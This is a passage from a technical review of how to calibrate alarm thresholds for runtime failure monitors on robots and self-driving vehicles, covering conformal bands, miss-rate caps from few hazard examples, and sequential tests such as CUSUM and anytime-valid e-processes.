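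Setting a separate 5% threshold for each moment brings back the problem of many chances for a false alarm. If a run had ten independent moments, 40% of successful runs would cross a threshold at least once. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, explain this problem and compare such "pointwise" thresholds with a functional conformal band, which treats a run's whole sequence of scores as one observation. The band takes five steps:

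1. Put the successful calibration runs on a common time axis and divide them into a group A, with about 30% of the runs, and a group B with the rest.
2. Use group A to calculate the average score μ(t) and a typical spread m(t) at each time t.
3. For each run in group B, find its largest standardized rise above the average, R = max over t of [s(t) − μ(t)] / m(t), where s(t) is the score at time t.
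4. Sort the values of R and take the one at the conformal rank as q.
5. Set the threshold at time t to μ(t) + q × m(t).

A new run crosses this threshold at some point if and only if its R exceeds q, so the rank argument applies to R just as it did to the highest score. The band therefore also relies on an episode maximum, taken after adjusting the scores for what is normal at each stage.

Putting runs in group A leaves fewer for calibration. Dividing 19 runs this way leaves 13 in group B, so the smallest possible cap rises from 5% to 7.1%. A 5% cap would require about 28 runs in total.

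ReAP uses one neural network to judge from the current images whether a run is failing, and another to predict the risk after the policy's next action. Liu and colleagues compared six kinds of time-varying threshold for the first network, averaging the results over caps from 5% to 25%. With the OpenVLA policy, pointwise thresholds raised the first alarm 15% of the way through a failed run on average, compared with 45% for the best functional band, counting a missed failure as 100%. But pointwise thresholds also raised many more false alarms, and their balanced accuracy was 0.62, compared with 0.74 for the band.

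A band can perform worse than a constant threshold. When Huang and colleagues tried a band on their surgical robot, the wrist camera's false alarms fell from two to none, but its detection rate dropped from 95.6% to 87.5%. For another score, which measured how much the policy's sampled actions varied, the band raised the false-alarm rate from 0% to 17.5% and cut the detection rate from 29.4% to 10.0%. A developer should compare the two methods on separate validation data, because choosing between them on the calibration runs would undermine the rank argument.

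Time alignment can undermine it too. The best band in ReAP measures time as a fraction of the run, but a run's length is unknown until it ends. Liu and colleagues therefore rescale each calibration run by its actual length and each new run by the average length of successful runs. This workaround is sensible, but it treats new runs differently from calibration runs, so their ranks need not be equally likely.

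### Leaving out the small-sample correction

The conformal rank uses n + 1 rather than n because the new run takes a place in the ranking. Some monitors use the ordinary empirical quantile, without this correction. With 20 calibration runs and α = 5%, the ordinary quantile can put the threshold at rank 19, so that 5% of the calibration runs exceed it. The average false-alarm rate for new runs is then 2/21, or 9.5%. The corrected rank is 20, which lowers the average rate to 4.8%.

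Liu and colleagues use plain quantiles and state that their band has no finite-sample guarantee. Their monitor also raises an alarm when either of its two networks does, so even if each network's false-alarm rate were validly capped at α, the combined rate could reach 2α. In one test with α = 15%, the combined monitor raised false alarms on 21 of 75 successful OpenVLA runs, or 28%. With another policy, pi-0, it did so on 3 of 90, or about 3%.

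The developer can keep the combined rate within α in two ways. The first is to give each network half the cap, although two caps of 2.5% would require at least 39 runs instead of 19. The second is to put both scores on a common scale chosen beforehand, take the higher one at each moment, and calibrate on the maximum of that combined score.

Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) also use the plain quantile in *Robot-WATCHDOG*. Their monitor tracks the objects on a robot's table and compares their movements with those in successful demonstrations. They had only a few tens of demonstrations for calibration and say that their α "should be read as indicative". With α = 5%, the monitor raised alarms on 0.2% to 3% of ordinary time steps. These figures don't show whether the false-alarm rate stayed within the 5% cap, because α applies to whole runs, not time steps, and the alarms could have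 come from one run or from many.

The main detection results for Robot-WATCHDOG are averaged over α values from 80% to 95%. At those levels, the band allows most successful runs to trigger a false alarm at some point. Robot-WATCHDOG's stronger score worked best with α between 5% and 15%, which is closer to a usable range, but its learned score became competitive only when α was at least 85%.

Ward and colleagues describe their false-alarm rate as guaranteed, although they define the threshold as a plain quantile. They capped the false-alarm rate at 15% and repeatedly split 14 successful runs into seven for calibration and seven for testing. Their best monitor raised no alarm on 87.9% of the successful test runs, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across the splits. They suggest that the small sample made some calibration sets unrepresentative.

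The rank argument supports that explanation. If the threshold was the highest of the seven calibration scores, as the corrected rule requires, the monitor should raise no alarm on 87.5% of the test runs on average, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The reported figures are very close to this, so the tiny sample is enough to explain the wide variation. A plain quantile could also put the threshold at the second-highest score, and the average would then be only 75%.

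### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee doesn't limit misses. Huang and colleagues showed this by testing several scores with the same 19 runs per task and the same 5% cap. One score used the surgical monitor's neural network but measured only how uncertain its predictions were. With the wrist camera, it stayed within the cap, raising no false alarms in 80 successful runs, but it detected only 4.1% of the failures. Capping the miss rate requires examples of hazards, which the next section discusses.

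The cap also applies to the overall rate across the conditions in the calibration set, so the rate in any one condition can exceed it. Suppose 90% of a car's ordinary drives are in dry weather, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 10% are in rain, with a rate of 41%. The overall rate is 5%, but the monitor is unusable in rain. A developer can set a separate threshold for each condition, as Huang and colleagues did for each surgical task, but each threshold then needs at least 19 ordinary runs from its condition, so ten combinations of weather and road type would need at least 190.

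If conditions change after calibration, the guarantee no longer applies. Ward and colleagues list changes in the environment, operator behavior, hardware wear and sensor drift as likely causes, and they acknowledge that their own use of the method violates exchangeability. They suggest recalibrating during long deployments. Huang and colleagues' guarantee also holds only if future successful runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs.

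Even who controls the robot can matter. Huang and colleagues compared successful runs by their policy with human demonstrations of the same tasks. The policy's median scores were 2% to 8% lower, and its scores sometimes varied much less. Thresholds calibrated on the demonstrations would probably have been too high for the policy, which would have reduced false alarms but increased misses.

Park and colleagues go further and apply thresholds from familiar tasks to tasks that are new to the monitor. They say that exchangeability then holds only approximately, and defend the practice by showing that scores on successful runs look similar on familiar and new tasks. On one benchmark, balanced accuracy fell from 0.86 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new ones, while on another it hardly changed. Balanced accuracy combines false alarms with misses, so it can't show whether the false-alarm rate stayed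 within the cap.

A developer can check whether the threshold still holds by counting alarms on new successful runs. Suppose the threshold is the highest score from 19 calibration runs. If the new runs were exchangeable with those 19, five or more alarms in 20 new runs would occur only about 2.7% of the time. A count that high is good evidence that the threshold does not carry over to the new runs.

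## Capping the miss rate with few hazard examples

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that guaranteeing a monitor will detect failures requires either failure data or assumptions about what failures look like. A developer who has some hazard examples can cap the miss rate by applying the conformal method to those examples instead of to ordinary cases. The false-alarm rate then depends on how well the monitor's score separates hazards from ordinary cases.

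### Ranking a new case among known hazards

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, developed this approach for robots and driver warnings. Their algorithm needs M hazards that played no part in training the score. It then processes each new case in three steps:

1. Count the calibration hazards that score higher than the new case, and call this number N. If any hazards tie with the new case, add a random whole number between zero and the number of ties.
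2. Calculate q = (N + 1) / (M + 1).
3. Raise an alarm if q ≤ 1 − ε.

A q close to 1 means that nearly all the known hazards scored higher than the new case. If the new case is a hazard and is exchangeable with the others, q is equally likely to take each of the values 1/(M + 1), 2/(M + 1) and so on up to 1. The monitor misses the hazard only if q is above 1 − ε, and fewer than ε × (M + 1) + 1 of the M + 1 values are. Therefore

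probability of a miss ≤ ε + 1/(M + 1)

The second term arises because ranks are whole numbers. To meet a cap of ε*, the developer runs the algorithm with ε = ε* − 1/(M + 1). With 30 hazards and a 5% cap, ε is 1.8%, and the monitor stays silent only if the new case scores below all 30 hazards. A new hazard does so with probability 1/31, or 3.2%.

The smallest sample that works for a 5% cap is 20 hazards, and Luo and colleagues recommend about 30. With either sample, the threshold is the lowest hazard score, so the extra ten hazards can lower it but not raise it. They therefore don't reduce false alarms, but they do make the threshold more reliable. As with false-alarm caps, the guarantee holds only on average, so a single threshold's true miss rate can exceed 5%. The chance of this is 36% (0.95^20) with 20 hazards and 21% (0.95^30) with 30.

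### How many hazards a stronger guarantee needs

Suppose a developer instead fixes the threshold first and wants to show, with confidence 1 − δ, that its miss rate is below ε. Luo and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed rate is likely to be from the true one:

true miss rate ≤ observed miss rate + √(log(1/δ) / (2M))

Even if the monitor catches every hazard in the sample, the right-hand side is at most ε only when

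M ≥ log(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = δ = 5%, that is 600 hazards. Halving the cap quadruples the requirement, whereas the conformal requirement only doubles.

This comparison exaggerates the advantage of the conformal method. Hoeffding's inequality allows for as much random variation as a rate near 50% would have, but a rate near 5% varies much less. The exact binomial calculation behind the umbrella algorithm works as well for hazards as for ordinary cases, and it gives much smaller numbers. The last two columns of the table use 95% confidence.

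| Cap on misses | Hazards for the average guarantee | Hazards by exact binomial calculation | Hazards by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 1.5 million |

The first column is for a threshold set at a hazard's score, which requires one fewer example than the algorithm above. Being confident in a single threshold therefore takes about three times as many hazards, rather than thirty times.

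A stricter guarantee on the miss rate can make the monitor less useful. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) describes software that watches surgical video and confirms when the surgeon has a good enough view to proceed safely. A false confirmation is the equivalent of a miss. When the limits on false confirmations were guaranteed only on average across calibrations, the software exceeded at least one of them in 19% to 32% of repeated calibrations. A stricter rule gave assurance for the particular calibrated system, but on the test videos it reduced correct, timely confirmations from 11 out of 62 to 6.

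### A limit on every rule that uses only ranks

Luo and colleagues also proved that a rule based on ranks can't make up for a shortage of hazards. If a rule guarantees a miss rate of at most ε from T hazard examples, using only the order of the scores, then

false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − (1 + T) × ε

With 50 hazards and a cap of 0.1%, the false-alarm rate is at least 1 − 51 × 0.001, or 94.9%.

In the proof, a new hazard is equally likely to take any of the T + 1 ranks, so a rule that stays silent at even one rank misses at least 1/(T + 1) of hazards. With 50 examples, that is about 2%, twenty times the cap. The rule can lower this rate only by sometimes raising an alarm regardless of rank. If it follows the ranking in a share γ of cases, its miss rate is at least γ/(T + 1), so γ can be at most (T + 1) × ε, which is 5.1% in the example. In the remaining 94.9% of cases, it raises an alarm whether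 or not there is a hazard.

The limit applies however good the score is. With 50 hazards, capping the miss rate at 1% requires a false-alarm rate of at least 49%, and the limit disappears only for caps of about 2% or more. The proof covers rules that use only the order of the scores, though the researchers conjecture that the result is more general. A developer can avoid this limit by assuming a shape for the tail of the hazard scores, as some methods do for ordinary scores. But a 0.1% cap depends on hazards so unusual that a sample of 50 would contain one only about 5% of the time, so the data could hardly test the assumption.

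### What the cap costs in false alarms

For their driving experiments, Luo and colleagues used Trajectron++, a network that predicts how other road users will move. A hazard meant that another road user would come too close to the car, and the score rose as the predicted distance shrank. The monitor therefore warned of dangerous movements rather than perception errors, but the calibration works the same way for both.

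The researchers took one trajectory from each nuScenes scene and averaged the results over 100 random splits. With 50 to 70 calibration hazards, the miss rate stayed within the bound and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. Results were similar with about 50 hazards from a dataset released by Lyft.

The nuScenes calibration set had only 105 scenes, so roughly half or more of the cases were hazards. If hazards were rare, at one case in 10,000, a monitor with a 5% miss rate and a 0.5% false-alarm rate would raise about 53 false alarms for each correct alarm.

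The second test used a simulated robot that tried to pick up objects. A hazard was a grasp that would fail, and the score came from a network that estimates the chance of success. With the miss rate capped at 5%, the monitor missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful grasps. With a 10% cap, it missed 10% and the false-alarm rate fell to 4%.

The researchers then replaced the score with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the bound, but the monitor raised alarms on 90% to 95% of the safe grasps. With a random score, a monitor can keep misses at 5% only by raising alarms in about 95% of all cases. The guarantee therefore holds even for a useless monitor, and only the false-alarm rate at the cap distinguishes it from a good one.

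Even a good score can produce many false alarms when the cap on misses is strict. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, tested two public detectors on photographs, where a hazard was any image containing fire or smoke. Each image's score was the highest confidence the detector gave to any box. Both detectors had AUROCs above 0.99, yet the false-alarm rate of one rose from 1.3% at a 10% cap on misses to 2.3% at 5% and 9.2% at 1%. For some fires, the detector drew no box, even with the minimum confidence set to 0.001. Those images score zero, so any threshold low enough to catch them raises an alarm on every image.

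*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that some guarantees for object detectors cover only detections matched to real objects and ignore the objects that the detector missed. Before relying on a guarantee of "95% coverage", a developer should check whether it counts pedestrians the detector missed.

### Changes in prevalence and in the mix of hazards

The algorithm never uses safe examples, so the miss-rate guarantee doesn't depend on how common they are. Luo and colleagues checked this by deleting safe examples from the calibration data, which raised the proportion of hazards but didn't materially change the results. A developer can therefore search years of recordings for hazards and calibrate on them without keeping the original proportion of safe examples.

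The miss rate can exceed the cap if the kinds of hazard change between calibration and service. If the calibration hazards are mostly pedestrians in daylight and those in service are mostly cyclists at night, a new hazard is no longer equally likely to take each rank. Even a change in the mix of familiar hazards can have this effect. At a 5% cap, one of Sandireddy's detectors caught 99.6% of images with both fire and smoke, 95.4% of those with only fire and 91.8% of those with only smoke. If smoke-only images became more common, the overall miss rate would rise toward 8%, even if the detector and each kind of image stayed the same. A separate threshold for each kind would prevent this but require more hazard examples.

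### Misses that happen together

The guarantee limits the chance of missing any one hazard, but misses can still be correlated. Luo and colleagues argue that this hardly matters to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision. It matters more to a company with a large fleet. Suppose its vehicles meet 1,000 hazards a year and the miss rate is exactly 5%. If misses are independent, the company will usually see between 36 and 64 misses, spread over the year. If instead fog accounts for 5% of hazards and the monitor misses exactly those, the yearly total will be about the same, but the monitors in many vehicles may fail on the same morning.

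The researchers found little sign of correlated misses in the Lyft data. With ε at 6%, the miss rate varied across the 100 random splits with a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, no more than chance would produce with samples of about 50 hazards. But this is weak evidence about a fleet, because each split mixed scenes from the whole dataset at random, which would have spread any difficult weather or location across the calibration and test sets.

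### Calibrating to the error a controller can tolerate

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone define a hazard as a perception error larger than the vehicle's controller can tolerate, since smaller errors are harmless. Their controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans several steps ahead. Alongside its normal plan, the controller always keeps a fallback plan that reaches a safe state without the suspect perception. The researchers proved that the system stays safe if the perception error remains within a chosen tolerance until the fallback begins.

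The method was tested on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centerline. It had trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, and its estimates became much worse in heavy weather. The tolerance was 7 degrees for heading and 1.3 meters for distance from the centerline, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The score came from a second network trained to reconstruct the clear-weather images. Its reconstruction error tends to be high for unfamiliar images.

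An alarm after the first intolerable error may be too late. From each calibration run that had such an error, Sinha and colleagues therefore kept only the score at the moment it first occurred. This also gives one independent example per run. For a risk setting δ and M runs with an intolerable error, they proved that

miss rate ≤ δ + 1/(M + 1) + TV

TV is the total variation distance between calibration and service conditions at the first intolerable error, which is the most that any event's probability can differ between the two. If TV is zero, the bound is unchanged. If it is 0.1, a 5% cap becomes 15%. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can bound TV tightly without further assumptions, so the term shows how a shift can weaken the guarantee but is hard to use as a correction.

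To keep the total variation distance between the calibration and test distributions at zero, the experiment used 100 calibration runs with the same controller and the same mix of weather as the test. During calibration, software with access to the aircraft's true position triggered the fallback at the first intolerable error. In 900 further runs, the miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting, and the false-alarm rate was close to zero for miss-rate caps as low as 5%. With a 10% cap, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

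A wider tolerance makes hazards rarer but requires the controller to drive more cautiously all the time, while a narrower one requires the fallback to start more often. A threshold calibrated for one controller may therefore be wrong for another, even if both use the same cameras and perception network.

### Simulated and staged hazards

Developers can simulate as many hazards as they want, but the guarantee then extends to real hazards only if they are exchangeable with the simulated ones. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) state this assumption in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*. Their monitor uses flight data, rather than a learned perception system, to warn a test pilot 0.25 seconds before a maneuver becomes unsafe. They simulated aircraft with randomly chosen characteristics until they had 50 unsafe runs, and calibrated the monitor on those. In further simulations,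 the miss rate stayed below the cap. For a real flight, the guarantee assumes that the aircraft's characteristics are another random draw from the same range, although test flights are meant to find out what those characteristics are.

People can also label simulated hazards when no formula defines them. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had a person watch a robot's runs and stop any that looked unsafe. The method can work with about 25 unsafe runs because it uses the same examples to build and calibrate the score. The researchers advise starting the runs from positions and speeds typical of real use, so the hazards resemble those the robot will meet.

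Staged hazards are likely to be too easy to detect. A test team may place a dummy pedestrian in the middle of the lane in good light, while the pedestrians that detectors miss are often distant or half hidden. Suppose hazard scores follow a bell curve and the developer sets the threshold to miss 5% of staged hazards. The monitor will miss 13% of real hazards if they score half a standard deviation lower on average, and 26% if they score a full standard deviation lower.

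A calibration set can contain many hazardous frames but few independent hazards if the frames come from only a few scenarios. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to test monitors that predict from a camera image whether a planned path will cause a collision. They set a 10% cap on misses and calibrated on many hundreds of hazardous frames, but all 40,455 frames in the study came from only 30 scenarios. On new scenarios, a single hazard threshold missed 22.5% of the dangerous frames with one underlying model and 19.5% with another. Adjusting the threshold to similar scenes lowered the miss rates to 10.4% and 11.6%, but the monitors then raised false alarms on 52% and 45% of safe frames.

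A few real hazards can show whether simulated ones are too easy. If real and simulated hazards are exchangeable, a real hazard has about a one-in-four chance of scoring in the lowest quarter of a large simulated set. Five independent real hazards would all score that low about once in a thousand times, so that result would be strong evidence that the simulated hazards are too easy.

Real hazards can also limit the miss rate when the simulation is poor. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) reports an image-classification test in which calibrating on computer-generated images alone failed to meet the target for some classes. The paper's method combines synthetic data with as few as 15 real examples and has a worst-case guarantee that holds however poor the synthetic data is. A simplified version for a monitor would take the threshold from simulated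 hazards but never set it above the third-lowest score among 15 real ones. A new real hazard scores below that limit with a probability of at most 3/16, so the average miss rate can't exceed 19%, however unrealistic the simulation. If the simulation is accurate, the miss rate will be no higher than the cap set on the simulated hazards.

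## Setting thresholds for alarms that accumulate over time

Drivers and fleet operators notice how many false alarms occur per hour, but the caps in the last three sections apply to single frames or episodes. A monitor running at 10 frames per second checks 36,000 frames an hour. If frames were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would produce 36 false alarms an hour. A limit of one false alarm per 100 hours covers 3.6 million frames, so it allows a per-frame rate of about 3 in 10 million.

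### Counting alarms instead of frames

False-alarm frames tend to come in runs, and a driver hears each run as a single alarm. If runs last L frames on average, a monitor with f frames per second and a false-alarm rate of F per frame raises

false alarms per hour = 3,600 × f × F / L

With runs of L = 12 frames, a rate F of 0.1% produces 3 alarms an hour instead of 36. A developer has to measure L at each threshold, because a higher threshold usually makes the runs shorter as well as rarer. If raising the threshold cuts F tenfold and L from 12 frames to 4, alarms fall only about threefold, from 3 an hour to 0.9.

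Setting the threshold in the same unit as the false-alarm budget is safer. For an hourly budget, the developer runs the monitor on long hazard-free recordings, merges neighboring alarm frames as the vehicle's software would, and counts the separate alarms at each candidate threshold. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 100 hours takes about 300 hours of driving without a false alarm.

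Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, show how much the unit matters on real roads. They studied cars that control their own speed and steering while the driver supervises. Every quarter of a second, their model estimated the chance that this assistance was about to disengage, which usually happened after the driver intervened. They defined a hazard as a disengagement within three seconds of the car starting to close in on the vehicle ahead. The model therefore predicted takeovers rather than perception errors, but the problem of units is the same.

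The data contained 308 such disengagements and 1,268 comparison windows, each up to three seconds long, in which the assistance stayed on. With a 5% target for quarter-second intervals, the false-alarm rate was 5.3% per interval but 10.0% per window. The windows averaged about nine intervals, so the rate would have been about 39% per window if false alarms had been independent across intervals. Correlation between intervals kept the per-window rate below that, but it was still nearly twice the per-interval rate.

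Wang and Zhou also set the threshold using the highest value in each window, again with a 5% target. False alarms then occurred in 5.3% of windows, and the detection rate fell from 57.1% to 48.0%. The interval threshold had seemed better because it allowed about twice as many false alarms per window. These per-window figures can't be converted to hourly rates, because the windows cover only selected moments when the car was closing in on another vehicle.

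### Three rules applied to the same scores

A rule that combines several frames can filter out a brief disturbance and still detect a hazard. Suppose a monitor running at 10 frames per second gives the scores below. Glare causes the high score at frame 2, and a hazard begins at frame 6.

| Frame | Score | Scores above 0.5 in the last five frames | Cumulative sum | Anytime-valid product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
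| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.91 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.82 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 3 (alarm) | 1.4 | 2.92 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 4 | 1.9 (alarm) | 5.84 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 5 | 2.3 | 10.5 |
| 11 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.8 | 21.0 (alarm) |

No single-frame threshold works here. One high enough to ignore the glare also misses the hazard, whose scores never exceed 0.8.

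The 3-of-5 rule raises an alarm when at least three of the last five scores exceed 0.5. The cumulative-sum test keeps a running total of each score minus a reference value of 0.3, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when it exceeds 1.5. The anytime-valid test starts with a value of 1, multiplies it by 1 + 2 × (score − 0.3) at each frame, and raises an alarm when it reaches 20.

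The next table gives the delay after frame 6 for a car traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The last column assumes braking at 8 m/s² and gives the car's speed at the point where it would have stopped if it had braked at frame 6.

| Rule | Delay | Distance traveled | Speed at the original stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of the last 5 | 0.2 s | 6 m | 35 km/h |
| Cumulative sum | 0.3 s | 9 m | 43 km/h |
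| Anytime-valid | 0.5 s | 15 m | 56 km/h |

These delays can't be used to rank the rules, because the three thresholds would give different numbers of false alarms. A fair comparison has to first fix the number of false alarms allowed, then set each rule's threshold to match.

### Alarms after m of the last n frames

If frames are independent, the 3-of-5 rule greatly reduces false alarms. A new alarm starts when the current score exceeds the frame threshold and exactly two of the previous four scores did too. If each ordinary frame has a small probability p of exceeding the threshold, the probability that a new alarm starts on a given frame is about 6p³. With p = 1%, the monitor raises about one false alarm every five hours, compared with 360 an hour for a single-frame rule. To limit false alarms to one per 100 hours, p can be no higher than 0.36%.

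Correlation between frames can remove nearly all of this benefit. Suppose the same 1% of frames exceed the threshold but always in runs of ten, as they might while the car passes a reflective sign. Each of the 36 runs an hour then triggers the rule, so false alarms are about 170 times as frequent as they would be if frames were independent. Choosing n longer than a typical disturbance, and m close to n, restores some protection but lengthens the delay.

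The shortest possible delay is m − 1 frames, so its length in seconds depends on the frame rate. At the two frames per second that nuScenes labels, a 3-of-5 rule delays the alarm by at least one second, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 30 meters. Wang and Zhou used a stricter rule to decide when a car had begun closing in on another, requiring a closing speed of at least 0.5 m/s in four consecutive quarter-second intervals, which takes one second of data.

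### The cumulative-sum test and the average time to a false alarm

Counting frames above a threshold treats a score of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. The cumulative-sum test, which Ewan Page introduced in 1954, keeps that information. In its ideal form it adds up the logarithm of the likelihood ratio r from the earlier sections:

W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + log r(t))

The return to zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a deficit that a later hazard would have to overcome. The threshold follows directly from the budget. As *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) explains, a threshold of log γ guarantees an average time to a false alarm of at least γ frames. The average delay is approximately

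delay = log γ / I

where I is the average of log r over hazardous frames. According to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022), no rule with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case average delay. The worst case is the natural standard because, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) notes, no rule is fastest for every possible starting time of the hazard.

For one false alarm per 100 hours at 10 frames per second, γ is 3.6 million and log γ is 15.1. In the simulated monitor used earlier, hazards score three standard deviations above ordinary cases on average, so I = 3²/2 = 4.5 and the formula predicts a detection delay of 3.4 frames. The sum usually jumps past the threshold, and correcting for this gives a delay of about four frames, or 0.4 seconds and 12 meters of travel. A single-frame threshold with the same false alarm rate would catch 2.2% of hazardous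 frames and take 4.5 seconds on average to detect a hazard, or 134 meters of travel.

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ, a strict false-alarm budget adds little delay when the score is good. Allowing one false alarm an hour instead of one per 100 hours would shorten the delay by only about one frame. A poor score lengthens the delay much more. With an average difference of one standard deviation, I is 0.5 and the delay is about 30 frames, or 90 meters.

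If false alarms arrive at a constant rate and average 100 hours apart, the chance of at least one in any 100-hour period is 63%.

A developer who knows how often hazards begin can set the threshold by precision instead. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes a test by Albert Shiryaev that updates the probability that a hazard has begun after every frame. If the monitor raises an alarm when this probability reaches 1 − α, at most a fraction α of its alarms will come before the hazard begins. When hazards begin once in 100 hours, reaching a probability of 50% takes about 15.1 units of log evidence, the same as the cumulative-sum threshold above. The two thresholds match because one real alarm and one false alarm per 100 hours give a precision of 50%. Reaching 90% takes 2.2 more units, which the better monitor accumulates in half a frame.

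All these figures assume independent frames and a known likelihood ratio. If each piece of evidence persists for five frames, the sum counts it five times, and log γ is far too low a threshold. In *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by calibrating on whole episodes. Their evidence comes from simulated robot arms, not road vehicles. The robot policies they monitored produce each action by gradually refining random noise, and their score measures how sharply the path from noise to action bends.

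From each score, they subtracted the average score of successful episodes plus a slack of a quarter of a standard deviation, then accumulated the remainder as in the example above. They used conformal calibration on the peak sums of 50 successful episodes to set the threshold at the 46th lowest peak, which keeps the average false-alarm rate to at most 10% per episode. This method also avoids a weakness of time-varying conformal thresholds, which had no real calibration data for the late stages of 26% to 55% of the failed episodes.

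Across eight combinations of policy and benchmark, the detection rate averaged 66% and ranged from 40% to 87%. The median alarm came 18 to 34 decisions before the end of the failed episode, but failed episodes run until a time limit, so this doesn't measure the delay between the failure and the alarm. In one example, a pitcher slipped from the gripper at about the 21st decision and the alarm followed several decisions later. The monitor missed mistakes that the policy made confidently, such as turning on the wrong burner.

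### Tests that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm

An anytime-valid test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which is a stricter guarantee than one on the average time to a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a valid monitor as one for which this probability is at most α, however long it runs.

The product in the example behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at each frame that the score will exceed 0.3. If the expected score on ordinary frames is at most 0.3, given everything seen so far, the gambler's expected amount never rises above 1. This remains true if the gambler stops on reaching 1/α, so the probability of reaching 1/α, multiplied by 1/α, is at most 1. The probability is therefore at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20, and no calibration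 data is needed to set it.

The test doesn't need independent frames, but each frame's expected score, given everything seen so far, must not exceed the reference value of 0.3. After one frame of glare, the next frame probably has glare too, and its expected score may be well above 0.3. The guarantee then fails unless the developer raises the reference value enough to cover frames in the middle of a long disturbance, which makes real hazards harder to detect.

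*Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans, 2026) applies such a test to software that follows one object through a video. The test multiplies its running value by 1 + λ × (ε − M), where M is the tracking quality, ε is the lowest acceptable quality, and λ is the size of the bet, which the test adjusts using past frames. With α = 10%, false alarms stayed below 10% on all four video collections. The average delay was 0.9 to 2.8 seconds on three of them and 3.4 to 5.9 seconds on the fourth, where objects moved slowly and tracking got worse gradually. A vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 177 meters in 5.9 seconds. These delays are optimistic because the main experiment calculated M from the object's true position, which isn't available to a vehicle in service.

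A fixed bet also becomes useless on a long drive. If ordinary scores stay at 0.15, the product in the example shrinks by 30% at each frame. After ten quiet seconds, a hazard like the one in the table would have to last almost six seconds just to bring the product back to 1. Starting a new test at every frame solves this, but the tests must then share the error budget. *E-detectors* (2022) shows that the detection delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the hazard begins.

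A limit on the chance of a false alarm over a fixed period is easier to meet. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that, for a version that adds up the products of all the tests started so far, the chance of a false alarm within m frames is at most m/A, where A is the threshold. Keeping that chance to 5% over 100 hours requires a threshold of 72 million. The natural logarithm of this threshold is 18.1, only 3 more than the cumulative-sum threshold for an average of one false alarm in the same period.

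### Monitoring a learned barrier certificate

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use an anytime-valid test to check a safety argument while a system runs. A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and never rises on average as the system moves. If all three conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe region is at most B's starting value. When a neural network learns B from examples, the third condition may not hold.

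The monitor multiplies its evidence by 1 + λ × (the latest change in B). It sets λ higher when B has been rising and to zero when B has recently been falling, so quiet periods don't reduce the evidence. A hazard means that the certificate is invalid, and a false alarm is an alarm raised while the certificate is valid. The guarantee caps false alarms at α per episode.

For an episode of K steps, the threshold at step t is

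a^(K − t) / α

With a = 1, the threshold is constant. With a > 1, it starts high and falls to 1/α, so early fluctuations don't trigger alarms and the cap still holds. With a < 1, it starts low and rises to 1/α, which gives earlier alarms but loosens the cap to α × a^(1 − K). Cao and colleagues proved that if a threshold fixed in advance falls below 1/α at any step, some valid process will break the cap of α.

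They tested two simulated systems with valid certificates, with 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states and α = 5%. One system produced no false alarms. The table gives the other system's results at the starting state with the most false alarms.

| Threshold over the 400 steps | Guaranteed cap | Highest measured false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from about 7 to 20 | 13.6% | 3.5% |
| Constant at 20 | 5% | 0.9% |
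| Falls from about 1,090 to 20 | 5% | 0.1% |

The measured rates are well below the caps because the guarantee has to cover every possible valid process. This caution makes detection slower. On a system whose learned certificate was invalid from the start, the evidence took about 300 of the 400 steps to reach 20.

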